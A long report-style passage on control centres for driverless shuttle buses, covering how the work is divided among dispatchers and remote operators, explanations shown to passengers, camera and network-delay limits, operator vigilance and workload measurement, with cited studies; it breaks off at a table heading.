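Some of the older scenarios come from shuttles that needed help with ordinary traffic. Wolf and colleagues studied safety drivers at two locations, using training documents, interviews and visits to the routes. The drivers' tasks included clearing the vehicle to cross a junction or a pedestrian crossing. Wolf and colleagues expect Level 4 vehicles to handle such tasks on their own, so they did not simply transfer the safety drivers' tasks to the remote operator. A shuttle that needed clearance at every junction would keep its operator busy all day, and the control centre would save very little work.

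However, this is an expectation about Level 4 vehicles, not the result of testing a particular bus. Waymo's account of requests that resolve themselves is consistent with it, but Waymo does not say which situations they involve. Perhaps many only require waiting, as when a delivery van drives off before anyone has opened the video.

Recent publications can also make old difficulties look current. *The Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Nick and Deml, 2025) lists roadworks with incomplete yellow lines, unusual traffic signs, traffic lights and poor visibility as typical problems, but it relies on studies from 2018 and 2022. The list is a good starting point for questions to a manufacturer. The manufacturer should demonstrate on the planned route whether a bus on sale today still stops at incomplete yellow lines.

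Better driving software will do less to reduce the other requests. The DLR researchers expect that passenger emergencies and vehicle malfunctions may always require human support, even if vehicles one day drive themselves everywhere. As buses get better at handling puddles and parked vans, operators will probably spend a growing share of their day on jammed doors and worried passengers.

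## How is the work in the control centre divided?

Bus companies had control centres long before driverless buses were planned. The staff compare the buses' positions with the timetable, divert buses around closed roads, tell passengers about delays, and call out mechanics or an ambulance. Such centres use a kind of program called an Intermodal Transport Control System. According to *Mockup einer Betriebsleitstelle für automatisierte Shuttlebusse*, a design for a shuttle control centre, the software for monitoring driverless shuttles could be added to a conventional system of this kind. But the staff have never had to help with the driving. If a double-parked van blocks a conventional bus, the driver finds a way past and may not tell the control centre.

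### Where the driver's tasks go

The automated driving system takes over the driving, but bus drivers also check the bus before leaving the depot, decide whether to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, answer questions, notice when a passenger is unwell and report accidents. Most of this other work moves to the control centre.

Staff still check the bus at the depot. In the framework of Wolf and colleagues, a field operator unplugs the bus from its charger, checks that it is roadworthy and switches on the sensors and actuators. A remote operator then tests the connection to the bus, activates the automated driving system and authorises the departure. In the evening the remote operator deactivates the system, and a field operator plugs the bus back into its charger. Software could eventually test the connection and activate the system, but a person will still have to inspect the tyres.

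Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, sort the Technical Supervisor's work into seven categories: monitoring, clearing manoeuvres or deactivating a vehicle, specifying manoeuvres, remote driving, coordinating the fleet, communication, and other tasks, such as documenting incidents. They use "monitoring" to mean watching the fleet closely enough to notice when a vehicle reports a problem, which does not require constant observation of each bus. Control-centre staff already coordinate fleets and communicate with passengers, but clearing manoeuvres, specifying manoeuvres and remote driving are new to them.

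The seven categories come from a review of publications on control centres for automated vehicles, buses, trains and aircraft, followed by an expert workshop. Nobody was yet working as a Technical Supervisor, so the researchers invited developers of automated vehicles and of control-centre interfaces instead. Bus dispatchers would have been a useful addition, because they have experience of handling several problems at once.

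*Requirements of Future Control Centers in Public Transport* (Kettwich and Dreßler, 2020), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used a task analysis to derive requirements for a workplace that handles driverless on-demand shuttles. Schwindt and colleagues summarise the study's categories as monitoring, remote control, dispatching, communication and management. Remote control here covers tasks that place very different demands on the operator, from giving a single clearance to driving remotely. DLR also interviewed control-centre staff about their tasks, disruptions and workplaces, according to Dreßler's *User-needs-based design of public transport with autonomous vehicles* (2021).

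Driverless trains and airport people movers offer another model. *Human Supervision of Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Operations and Associated Passenger Communications*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, compares their control centres with those that fleets of driverless road vehicles will need. In both cases, the centre has to talk to passengers and send staff to a vehicle in trouble. The comparison has limits because a people mover runs on its own track and doesn't have to deal with other traffic, such as deciding whether to pass a delivery van.

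Researchers largely agree on which tasks a control centre has. Wolf and colleagues compared 21 publications and found few gaps, but a good deal of disagreement about names. The informal UN paper includes driving in "remote management", but Shi and colleagues point out that some researchers use the term for everything except driving, including dispatching and talking to passengers. A transport company that buys "remote management" from a service provider should therefore have the tasks listed in the contract.

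### Who gives the clearance?

There is less agreement about how to divide the tasks among people. *Roles in the Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (Schrank and Kettwich, 2021) proposes three central roles and several peripheral ones. *Roles in the remote operation of highly automated vehicles* (Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl, 2022) describes the central roles in more detail, based on an analysis of control-centre tasks and of scenarios like those in DLR's catalogue.

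A Remote Coordinator runs the centre, gives remote assistance, and makes sure that staff notice, resolve and document every incident. The coordinator passes remote driving to Remote Driving Operators. At least one Remote System Operator looks after the technology. This person configures the software, reviews video, categorises objects that the automation could not classify, and helps analyse incidents. At the puddle, for example, the coordinator would clear the shuttle to continue, and the system operator might afterwards label the reflection so that the next shuttle is more likely to recognise it.

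Schwindt and colleagues divide the work differently. Their Dispatcher monitors and coordinates the fleet and does most of the communication, while a Teleoperator handles everything that affects how a particular vehicle moves, from clearances to remote driving. Wolf and colleagues' division is very similar, but they call the dispatcher a Fleet Manager because the job includes tasks other than dispatching, such as checking the batteries and managing error messages. They developed their framework in regular meetings of experts in remote operation, vehicle automation, fleet operation, mobile communications and testing. One co-author works for the shuttle manufacturer EasyMile.

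An older concept divides the centre into services instead of individual roles. Feiler, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2020) interviewed experts, observed work and reviewed literature for *Concept of a Control Center for an Automated Vehicle Fleet*, and proposed an emergency service, a fleet service and a teleoperation service. They expect this structure to adapt easily to demand, presumably because, as the fleet grows, the centre can add staff to one service without reorganising the others.

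| Proposal | Watches the fleet | Gives clearances and guidance | Drives remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl | Remote Coordinator | Remote Coordinator | Remote Driving Operator |
| Schwindt and colleagues | Dispatcher | Teleoperator | Teleoperator |
| Wolf and colleagues | Fleet Manager | Remote Operator | Remote Operator |
| Feiler and colleagues | Fleet service | Teleoperation service | Teleoperation service |

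The important difference is in the third column. For a Level 4 bus, clearances and guidance will probably make up most of the driving-related work, so in DLR's model the person who oversees the fleet handles most requests without a handover. Schwindt and colleagues see this advantage and suggest that, if incidents are frequent enough, dispatchers could also clear manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and pass on only the cases in which someone has to specify a manoeuvre or drive.

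However, a clearance can need more attention than a single click, especially if the operator has to keep watching until the shuttle is past the puddle. Nobody oversees the other buses during that time. Similarly, stopping a vehicle remotely is quick enough for a fleet manager to do, but Wolf and colleagues are not sure that someone who has been watching the whole fleet knows enough about one vehicle to decide whether to stop it. These are good reasons to leave clearances to the remote operator, except in fleets so small that one person can know what every bus is doing.

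### One request from start to finish

Wolf and colleagues use the term unmonitored automated driving for the state in which a bus sends its position and condition to the control centre but no remote operator is connected. Ideally, every bus in the fleet spends nearly the whole day in this state, leaving it only when something interrupts the drive, such as a delivery van blocking the way.

When the bus stops, it sends a request for assistance, and the centre must decide who answers. In the control centre imagined in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), software rates each request by its urgency, the type of vehicle and other characteristics, and places it in a queue. It then matches the request with the next suitable operator who is free, since some may be better qualified for buses than others. In Schwindt and colleagues' workflow, a dispatcher forwards the request. The TUM Chair of Ergonomics'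 *Teleoperations Control Center* describes a simulator in Munich where a dispatcher works with two remote operators. The simulator includes an incident list for setting priorities and assigning staff.

Software can assign a request within a second, but it can only rank the request by what the bus reports. A bus that blocks an ambulance, as a robotaxi did in Austin, may not detect that it is doing so, and the fire brigade will report the problem to a person by telephone. It therefore seems sensible to have software sort the queue and allow a dispatcher to change the order.

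The remote operator can start work before the bus has stopped. In the process described in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator receives a notification during the minimal risk manoeuvre, connects and assesses the scene, but takes over only once the vehicle has reached a safe state. It remains open whether the operator should then have to request control or whether the vehicle should switch modes by itself and wait for commands. Either way, an operator who misjudges the mode may wait needlessly or send a command by accident.

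If the van has driven off, the operator tells the bus to continue on its calculated path. If the van is still there, the operator has to enter an alternative manoeuvre, such as a path around it. Wolf and colleagues' general scheme also allows remote driving here. They removed this option from their version for Germany, where the law did not permit it when they wrote. The trial ordinance of December 2025 has since made it permissible.

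If an alternative manoeuvre fails, for example because the network is too poor, the bus stays in its minimal risk condition. If the manoeuvre succeeds, the operator watches the bus drive on and disconnects when satisfied that all is well. The request goes back to the dispatcher.

If the operator cannot solve the problem, it also goes back to the dispatcher, who looks after the passengers and arranges a replacement bus. In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, the remote operator deactivates the automated driving system, and the fleet manager sends a field operator to the bus. Field staff may still need data about the fault from the control centre while they repair it.

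Each request passes from one person to another at least twice, and Schwindt and colleagues found that hardly anyone had studied these handovers. It is unclear when they should happen, what information the dispatcher should pass on, and in what form. A dispatcher might know that a passenger on the bus behind the van has just reported chest pains. If the remote operator is not told, they will plan a path around the van without knowing that the passenger needs an ambulance.

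Finally, somebody has to record what happened. Schwindt and colleagues recommend that software do most of this automatically. When two people have dealt with a request, the record should also show which of them gave clearance.

### One operator or several?

The main argument for separate roles is that one person's attention is limited. Dix and colleagues, cited by Wolf and colleagues, argue that one person cannot support a vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because building situation awareness is too demanding. Workload measurements are needed to establish how far this is true. But if the only person on duty is guiding a bus around a van, nobody is free to respond if a passenger collapses on another bus.

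The jobs also suit different people. Dispatchers have to be good at coordinating processes. Remote operators must be able to make decisions from camera images, maps and vehicle data alone, and to cope with sudden stress after possibly hours of very little work. Schwindt and colleagues would also give dispatchers good communication systems and remote operators a steering wheel or joystick. A centre that only gives remote assistance may not need the steering wheel, so the difference in equipment is a weaker reason to separate the roles.

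Separating the roles also allows dispatchers and remote operators to have different employers. Schwindt and colleagues expect dispatchers to work for the bus company, ideally near the fleet, while remote operators could work for a service provider that helps several fleets on demand, from anywhere with a stable connection. For a town with three shuttles, sharing operators might be the only affordable way to have someone available late at night. In Germany, the provider's staff would need the manufacturer's training for each type of vehicle, so they could help only the types they had been trained on. Handovers would also become harder, because the dispatcher and the remote operator would work for different companies and might never meet.

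If one operator does both jobs, these handovers are unnecessary. Someone who has just looked at the van can explain the delay to passengers without asking a colleague. The work is also more varied, which may reduce the boredom that impairs attention. Wolf and colleagues consider this arrangement conceivable in a small fleet. Under SAE International's definitions, a dispatcher who takes over a vehicle becomes a remote operator.

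Whether to have a separate remote operator should therefore depend on fleet size. With a handful of buses, that operator would probably be idle for most of the shift, and the company can manage with one person as long as a colleague is on call. In a larger fleet, several buses will often have problems at the same time, which justifies a separate operator. The number of buses at which this happens depends on how often they stop and need help and on how long each case takes. Wolf and colleagues give no figure for it.

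### Explaining an unexpected stop

Passenger contact does not belong clearly to either job. Wolf and colleagues assign it mainly to the fleet manager and mention that a customer support team could answer general questions. They also want remote operators to be able to speak directly to passengers on a bus they are helping. In Germany, the Technical Supervisor must contact the passengers immediately after a minimal risk manoeuvre. Schwindt and colleagues treat both of their roles as parts of the Technical Supervision, so either person could contact the passengers. An outside call centre presumably could not do this unless its staff were qualified as the Technical Supervisor's assistants.

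A display inside the bus can help passengers before anyone speaks to them. In an online study, Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, asked 49 people to imagine that their shuttle had stopped behind a car blocking the road. Each participant saw five versions of a map display, in random order. The plainest did not explain the stop. The others added one piece of information at a time: that the shuttle had detected an obstacle, that it had sent a request to technical assistance, how long the delay would be, and what would happen next.

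After each version, participants rated how well they understood the shuttle and could predict what it would do. A second questionnaire dealt with usability.

| Information on the display | Understanding and predictability (mean) | Usability (mean) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 2.78 | 4.29 |
| Obstacle detected | 3.39 | 4.91 |
| + request sent | 3.56 | 4.79 |
| + expected delay | 3.86 | 5.16 |
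| + next steps | 4.13 | 5.06 |

All four explanations scored significantly better for understanding than no explanation. "Obstacle detected" alone produced the largest single gain. None of the later additions made a significant difference on its own, but two together did. For usability, the only significant difference was between no explanation and the version that ended with the expected delay. The extra information did not seem to overwhelm anyone.

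When participants imagined being late for an appointment, they rated the current time, the arrival time and the expected delay as more important than before. This may be the most useful result for a bus company, since many passengers have a train to catch. The expected delay is the hardest of the three to provide, because the researchers could choose a figure to put on the screen, but nobody in a real control centre knows when the driver of a delivery van will return. The display could show a range, or tell passengers when to expect the next update.

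The study is better evidence of which explanations people prefer than of how they would behave. The participants looked at still pictures at home and could take as long as they liked. They also saw all the versions, so they may have guessed that more information was supposed to be better. The questionnaire recorded how well they felt they understood the shuttle. The researchers tested only one situation, which had an obvious cause, and a bus that stops for no visible reason would probably need a better explanation than one stuck behind a car.

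There is a strong case for displaying a short explanation on board. The text costs little, and the bus can show it when a network failure has cut off the intercom or when one operator is handling ten stopped buses. But the bus should display "request sent" only if the control centre has confirmed receipt. Otherwise, passengers may wait for help that nobody knows they need.

### Emergencies, disabled passengers and security

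Wolf and colleagues make the fleet manager responsible for answering emergency calls from inside and outside the bus, alerting the emergency services and starting safety measures such as the hazard lights. If emergency crews need the bus moved when they arrive, the fleet manager can bring in a remote operator or field staff. If an accident happens while a remote operator is already connected, the operator informs the fleet manager and makes the emergency call if necessary. Both the fleet manager and the remote operator should be able to open the doors, so that passengers can evacuate without waiting for a handover.

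Passengers are sometimes best placed to help because they are already on board. Schwindt and colleagues suggest that staff may have to ask them to give first aid or to remove an object that is keeping a door from closing. This works when the vehicle is busy, but not when the only passenger is ill. The control centre must therefore be able to send someone, so the distance to the nearest field operator matters as much for helping passengers as it does for repairs.

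Disabled passengers lose more than most when a vehicle has no driver. A driver can put out a ramp, ask people to free the wheelchair space or tell a blind passenger which stop this is. Neither Schwindt and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues assign these tasks to anyone. The vehicle can announce stops and extend a ramp automatically, and a remote operator could ask people over the loudspeaker to make room, but nobody in a control centre can push a wheelchair up the ramp. A company that removes the driver has to provide this help in another way, perhaps with an attendant on board or staff at certain stops.

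Communication has to work for everyone too. Each important message needs to be both visible and audible, because a voice link is of little use to a deaf passenger and a blind passenger cannot read "obstacle detected". Brandt and colleagues' results provide little evidence on this, because everyone in their sample had a driving licence and the displays were purely visual. People who cannot hold a licence, including blind people, are among those who depend most on buses.

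Passenger security depends partly on who is watching. Under Wolf and colleagues' framework, staff can look inside the vehicle, within local data protection rules, and must deal with emergencies that include vandalism. If one passenger threatens another, the operator can speak to them, call the police and stop the bus. But if stopping would leave the victim shut in with the attacker on an empty road, driving on to a busy stop could be safer. The operator has to decide this from interior video and sound, so control centres need agreed procedures and training for it.

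Passengers may also feel better with someone in charge on board. *Mockup einer Betriebsleitstelle für automatisierte Shuttlebusse* cites research from 2018 in which passengers considered it desirable to have a driver present or to be able to take over driving functions themselves in an emergency. Passengers can hardly take over a city bus, so the control centre has to be easy to reach and quick to answer.

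### Stavanger and Düsseldorf

On the Stavanger bus, according to Tu.no, a representative of the authorities stays on board to help passengers and deal with unforeseen problems, but does not drive. The bus is an eight-metre electric model from the Turkish manufacturer Karsan. Its original route is 2.6 kilometres long and includes traffic lights, roundabouts and a tunnel, with typical speeds of 40 km/h. The permission to run without a safety driver also covers a considerably longer route.

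The control centre uses xFlow, software from the Norwegian company Applied Autonomy. Operators can follow the bus at any time through live cameras over a 5G network, and they help when it sends a request. They must also approve certain manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or overtaking.

This arrangement avoids many of the difficulties with passengers, because an attendant is there to help someone in a wheelchair or a frightened child. It does not yet save much staff time, because the attendant replaces the driver and the control centre has to respond whenever the bus needs to overtake, which is routine in traffic. A longer route will probably bring more lane changes and therefore more requests. The arrangement could still ease the driver shortage if the attendant does not need a bus licence.

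In Düsseldorf, the transport company Rheinbahn is taking a different approach with the technology group Rheinmetall and MIRA, a supplier of remote-driving systems. Larkin (2026), in *Rheinmetall and MIRA Launch Pilot of Future Mobility Pilot*, reproduces their plans. Certified remote drivers are to drive on-demand shuttles from an operations centre, with a safety driver on board during the test phase. The shuttles would run on public roads between the airport terminal, the airport railway station and a nearby business campus. The partners announced a start in May 2026.

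Here the remote driver does the same driving from the control centre that a driver would do on board. Each moving shuttle needs its own remote driver, so any saving has to come from drivers switching to another vehicle while theirs waits for passengers. Remote drivers are also less free to deal with passengers than remote assistants are, because they cannot look away from the road to study the interior video. Once the safety driver leaves the shuttle, someone in the centre other than the remote driver will need to take emergency calls. The partners want to examine the safety and costs of remote driving, whether passengers accept it, and how it fits into existing traffic and control structures. Rheinbahn's chief executive, Annette Grabbe, has said that the company will use the data to decide whether remote driving can become a permanent part of its operations.

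## Why is it hard to judge traffic from a control centre?

The remote drivers in Düsseldorf and the operators in Stavanger do different jobs, but both see the street only through cameras. To learn what makes this difficult, Tener and Lanir observed several remote operation sessions and interviewed 14 experts for *Driving from a Distance* (2022). *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, lists the six categories of challenges that Tener and Lanir identified.

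| Challenge | What it involves | Does it affect remote assistance? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of physical sensing | No feeling of acceleration, slopes or resistance in the pedals | Hardly, since the vehicle steers and brakes itself |
| Human cognition and perception | Effort of understanding the scene, judging depth, knowing what the vehicle is doing | Yes |
| Video and communication quality | Low resolution or frame rate, delay | Poor pictures do, delay much less |
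| Interaction with humans | Unwell passengers, four-way stops, entry to closed sites | Yes |
| Impaired visibility | Narrow view, changing light, fixed viewpoint | Yes |
| Lack of sound | No sirens, horns, voices or engine noise | Yes |

The last column applies Shi and colleagues' distinction between assisting and driving and does not come from the interviews. Only the lack of physical sensing and most of the problems caused by delay occur almost entirely in remote driving.

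DriveU.auto's *Teleoperation Interfaces* (2022) gives a detailed account of the interviews, which come from a study the company supported. DriveU.auto has an interest in the subject because it sells low-delay video connections for remote operation. The paper reports that five of eight participants blamed delay for steering too much or too little, but it does not explain how these eight relate to the 14 experts. Perhaps only eight had driven remotely.

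Hardin and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four. One drove heavy goods vehicles and the rest drove passenger vehicles. Of the 16, 69% found remote driving more stressful than driving on board, and none found it less stressful.

### What the cameras leave out

Remote drivers cannot feel through the seat whether a turn was too sharp, as a driver on board can. One of Tener and Lanir's participants said they always ask their passengers how the turn was, but on a bus with standing passengers, asking afterwards is too late. Some remote drivers also become dizzy or nauseous, probably because their eyes register movement that their bodies do not feel. Heavy goods drivers told Hardin and colleagues they would like an alert when the vehicle starts to roll, because this is hard to see on video. A remote assistant can manage without most of these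 sensations, but will not feel the bus scrape a van's mirror.

Missing sound affects both remote driving and remote assistance. Drivers often hear an ambulance's siren before they can see it, and a shout may be the only sign that someone is standing beside the bus. Remote drivers disagree about how useful audio is, although three told Hardin and colleagues that it helped. A microphone is easier to justify for a remote assistant answering a request from a stationary bus, because the cause of the stop may be outside the cameras' view.

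Operators find it hard to judge depth because a camera image on an ordinary screen is flat. A driver on board judges a gap partly by using both eyes and partly by seeing near objects shift against distant ones as their head moves. A single camera on a stationary bus provides neither cue. The operator still has perspective, shadows and the familiar sizes of objects, which are usually enough to recognise a van but may not show whether a bus will fit past it. The vehicle's distance sensors can measure that gap far more accurately than a person can estimate it, so the screen should show the measurement.

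Field of view is another problem, because a screen that shows only what lies ahead leaves out a cyclist approaching from the side, while one that shows everything makes objects small. A 24-inch monitor viewed from 70 centimetres fills about 42 degrees of the operator's vision, so a 180-degree camera image on it appears at less than a quarter of its natural width. DriveU.auto notes that this squeezing can slow responses, and the remote drivers add that wide-angle lenses distort the picture and take effort to read. Adding a second image does not always help either. In a doctoral thesis, Mutzenich (2022) found that people's situation awareness was worse when they also had a rear-view image.

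A camera's viewpoint is also fixed. A bus driver who cannot see past a parked van can lean forward, but a remote operator can only switch to another camera. Remote drivers say this is a problem at T-junctions. However, they also say that the cameras sometimes give a better view than the driver's seat and that they need to turn their heads less to see around the vehicle.

Video takes up a lot of bandwidth, so when the network is weak the software compresses the picture further, which removes fine detail first. A large van will still be visible, but a police officer's hand signal or the ripples that distinguish a puddle from a solid object may not be. Hardin and colleagues' interviewees said that compressed video makes the surroundings harder to read and increases strain. One said that small objects strain the eyes even at high resolution.

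Finally, a remote operator has not seen what happened before they connected. The driver of a conventional bus who saw a man jump out of a delivery van with a parcel knows that he will be back in a minute, but the remote operator sees only a parked van. Haifa HCI's *Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation interfaces*, the web page of Tener and Lanir's project, describes the task as gaining situation awareness quickly, under heavy mental load and with impaired visibility. Working remote drivers avoid starting so suddenly if they can, but operators in a control centre that answers requests for assistance must do so with every call. One remote driver could not imagine wanting to change drivers during a trip, because it takes time to get one's bearings, and others said it took between a few minutes and an hour to feel immersed in the drive.

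### What delay does to steering

The picture on a remote driver's screen is already slightly old, because the vehicle has to record, compress and send it. The driver's command then needs time to travel back. The distance that the vehicle covers in the meantime is its speed multiplied by the total delay:

| Speed | Delay of 0.15 s | Delay of 0.25 s | Delay of 0.3 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 1.3 m | 2.1 m | 2.5 m |
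| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 2.1 m | 3.5 m | 4.2 m |

If a child steps into the road, a delay of 0.3 seconds means that a remotely driven vehicle at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres further before braking than it would with a driver on board. This is in addition to the distance it covers during the driver's normal reaction time.

Delay impairs steering even when nothing unexpected happens, because steering consists of constant small corrections. A bus travelling at 50 km/h and pointing two degrees away from the direction of its lane drifts about 15 centimetres sideways during a delay of 0.3 seconds. In a three-metre lane, a bus 2.55 metres wide has only about 22 centimetres on each side. The remote driver turns the wheel, sees no effect at first and may turn it further. When both corrections take effect, the bus swings too far the other way. Tener and Lanir's participants described this over-steering.

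One of those participants put the maximum delay for remote driving at 200 to 250 milliseconds. Hardin and colleagues cite research in which workload rises sharply once the total delay exceeds 150 milliseconds. The two figures are compatible, since driving can become exhausting before it becomes impossible. A varying delay is worse than a constant one, because drivers can learn how early to steer only if the delay stays the same. Some remote drivers felt used to the delay after one or two drives, others only after a couple of months.

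Clearance is much less sensitive to delay. The bus is usually standing still when the operator gives it, and a delay of 0.3 seconds adds little to a wait that has already lasted a minute. Once the bus moves off, its own software controls the steering and braking without relying on the network. Kettwich and colleagues give this as a reason why high-level commands work better over slow connections. Brecht and colleagues likewise say that sending the vehicle a path to follow minimises the effect of delay.

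But a clearance can still be out of date. While a bus waits to pass a van using the opposite lane, an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres during the network delay and almost 28 metres during the two seconds the operator takes to decide and click, so faster data transmission would barely help. The clearance should permit the bus to pass when the lane is free, and the automated driving system should check the traffic at the moment of departure.

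*Guiding, not Driving* describes delay as a bottleneck that will persist for the foreseeable future. *Research Needs in Teleoperation*, a German report on open questions, includes the connection to the vehicle among its areas of focus.

### When the connection fails

If the connection fails, a bus waiting for clearance can stay where it is, but a remotely driven vehicle has to stop without its driver. One remote driver told Hardin and colleagues that they felt "completely disempowered" until communication resumed, even though the vehicle has an emergency system for such cases. Another recommended a separate telephone link for speaking to passengers or the police.

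In May 2026, Brettin and colleagues proposed allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. This addresses a dilemma about losing the connection at roadworks. The vehicle cannot rely on its automated driving system to stop it safely if the roadworks lie outside that system's operational design domain, but if they lie inside it, it is unclear why the vehicle needed an operator.

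The researchers therefore want to define a separate operational design domain for remote operation. It may extend beyond the domain of the automated driving system, but only as far as a dedicated on-board system can still stop the vehicle safely. Beyond that limit, they consider both remote driving and remote assistance an unreasonable risk, with possible exceptions such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

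Other approaches focus on the road or the network. In the "free corridor" method, the operator keeps a stretch ahead of the vehicle clear so that it can brake there if the connection fails. Another method is to plan routes only where the network is good enough and adjust the vehicle's speed to the connection. Under Brettin and colleagues' proposal, the vehicle's safety no longer depends on the connection, but they still see a use for network measurements because a vehicle that keeps stopping is impractical.

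The dedicated stopping system is the weak point, because it has to perceive the construction site well enough to stop there without hitting a worker or surprising the driver behind, and the automated driving system may have been unable to perceive the site. The researchers concede that this limits how far remote operation can extend a vehicle's range. Finding a safe place to stop should still be easier than finding a way through. So far this is a concept with a worked example, and one of the four authors works for Vay, a remote-driving company that would have to meet such a requirement.

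The proposal gives a bus company reason to ask the manufacturer under which conditions the bus can stop safely if the connection fails while an operator is helping. The answer also has to cover conditions that change during the manoeuvre. If heavy rain starts while an operator is guiding the bus through roadworks, the bus may be outside the permitted conditions even if it has not moved.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

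Even a perfect picture helps only if someone is paying attention to it. Vigilance, the ability to stay attentive over a long period to rare and unpredictable events, tends to decline with time. Kettwich and colleagues cite as evidence *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), a driving-simulator study by the psychologist Eric Greenlee and two colleagues.

*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment in which 22 young adults sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions, a hazard the car's automation could not detect, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. By the end of the drive, they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning and reacted more slowly. Participants described the monitoring as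 difficult and stressful, even though they had little to do.

A later experiment with 60 licensed drivers and a similar task found a smaller loss, with accuracy falling by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared automated and manual driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. However, *Mind the road*, which combined a driving simulator with measurements of brain activity, found no significant overall change in response times to hazards over time. They rose slightly during partly automated driving and stayed about the same during manual driving.

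*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) attributes the decline to underload. A monotonous motorway and a car that does most of the driving demand so little of drivers that their attention slips. Remote drivers seem to have the opposite problem. When Hardin and colleagues asked about feeling disengaged, one driver replied, "We don't have that sensation. Ever." Another likened 100 kilometres of remote driving at 25 km/h in dense surroundings to 1,000 kilometres at 250 km/h on board. Most reported a break of 10 to 15 minutes every hour. Remote drivers need shorter sessions because fatigue reduces their attention, whereas a person watching automated vehicles may need more to do.

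Each simulator participant watched the road from inside a single car for hazards that the automation would miss. This resembles the work of a safety driver, or of a control-centre employee who has to watch a bus throughout its trip and stop it in an emergency. A German Technical Supervisor has a different job, because they may wait for the bus to report a problem. The experiments are a strong argument against any safety concept that depends on one person noticing a rare hazard late in a shift. They did not test how well people stay attentive when watching several vehicles. *Overloaded underloaded or in control* examines this with 24 people watching three to nine simulated vehicles.

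### Does waiting for requests solve the problem?

Supervision on request removes the need for constant vigilance, provided that the bus reliably recognises when it needs help. Researchers call a person who is not monitoring the driving situation "out of the loop". In the model that Kettwich and colleagues use, even someone with their hands on the wheel is out of the loop if they are not following the traffic. A remote operator waiting for requests is out of the loop by design, but has to get back into the situation suddenly when a request arrives.

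In *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, Walocha, Valerio and colleagues (2025) had participants in a simulator solve remote assistance tasks on a mock-up of an operator's dashboard, and varied how often the tasks arrived and how complex they were. Frequent, complex tasks took longer and led to more errors, as one would expect from overload. When tasks were rare, participants took longer to begin after a break. Performance on several measures was worst when tasks were both rare and complex.

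This finding is more relevant to remote assistance than the 40-minute drives are, because participants did the work of a remote assistant. It suggests that waiting for requests replaces one attention problem with another. The new problem is less dangerous in one respect, because a Level 4 bus has already stopped and an operator's slow start usually only delays passengers. A hasty or mistaken clearance is more serious.

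The problem may also grow as the buses improve, because better software will presumably leave operators with fewer but harder cases. Walocha and colleagues' participants did worst with that combination. Other useful work between requests could keep operators alert, which is one reason to combine their job with the dispatcher's. However, if this work is too absorbing to put down, it will also make them start late on requests. Practising difficult cases in a simulator would help too, since a good bus may provide too few of them.

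### Measuring workload from the body

A control centre could respond to overload or underload if it could detect them in time, but questionnaires come too late because operators fill them in after the task. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its experiment on monitoring ground and aerial vehicles. Participants rated their situation awareness after each trial, so the ratings could not show how it changed from moment to moment. The researchers recommend adding eye tracking and mention heart activity, skin conductance and brain activity as other possible measures. The experiment also had too few participants to show reliably whether the best type of display depends on the scenario. Its statistical power for such effects was between 0.13 and 0.69, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

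Researchers at DLR tried such measurements on remote assistants in *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (2025), using data from 37 participants at the prototype workplace that Schrank and colleagues evaluated. All had the technical qualifications that German law requires of a Technical Supervisor. They solved three assistance tasks, sometimes while listening to a digit every five seconds. They had to say whether each digit matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the digit two places earlier.

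Cameras recorded the participants' eyes, and sensors on the chest and palm recorded heart activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Only two of the eight indicators, pupil size and the general level of skin conductance, differed significantly between the levels of workload. Heart rate, blinking and the other eye measures did not. The researchers trained software on pupil size and skin conductance and tested it on participants left out of the training. It identified the correct one of three workload levels in 58% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

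Accuracy rose to 77% when the software only had to detect whether there was a second task. But two-thirds of the cases included one, so software that always reported a second task would have been right 67% of the time. The software also wrongly reported extra workload in about a third of the cases without a second task. An interface that removed information from the screen whenever the software reported extra workload would often remove it when the operator was coping well.

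Skin conductance contributed most to the result but did not differ significantly between the easier and harder versions. It may partly reflect speaking, which both versions required. Memorising digits is also a poor imitation of work in a busy control centre, as the researchers point out, and the session was probably too short to reveal fatigue.

In Walocha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, heart rate and its variability changed with how often tasks arrived. Task complexity affected the number of short peaks in skin conductance and how quickly they subsided. The results may differ because the two experiments created workload in different ways. If so, a control centre cannot rely on a single signal, and a system that detects overload caused by several simultaneous requests may miss the strain of one difficult case.

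These measurements are therefore useful for comparing workplace designs in laboratory studies that average over many people, but they are not yet reliable enough for deciding when an individual operator should hand over a bus. Operators would also have to accept them. Hardin and colleagues' interviewees thought that attention tracking might help drivers recognise when they need a break, but the researchers warn that drivers may feel monitored. Showing the readings only to the operator would avoid some of that concern, but the dispatcher would then not know from them that the operator is struggling.

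## What should the operator's screens show?

When a request comes in, the operator must quickly find out which bus has stopped, where and why. Researchers at DLR designed a workplace with seven screens for this purpose. Kettwich and colleagues first built it as a click-dummy, a series of screen images with some working buttons. Schrank and colleagues later set it up with six 24-inch monitors in two rows and a touchscreen in front of them.

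| Screen | Position | What it shows |
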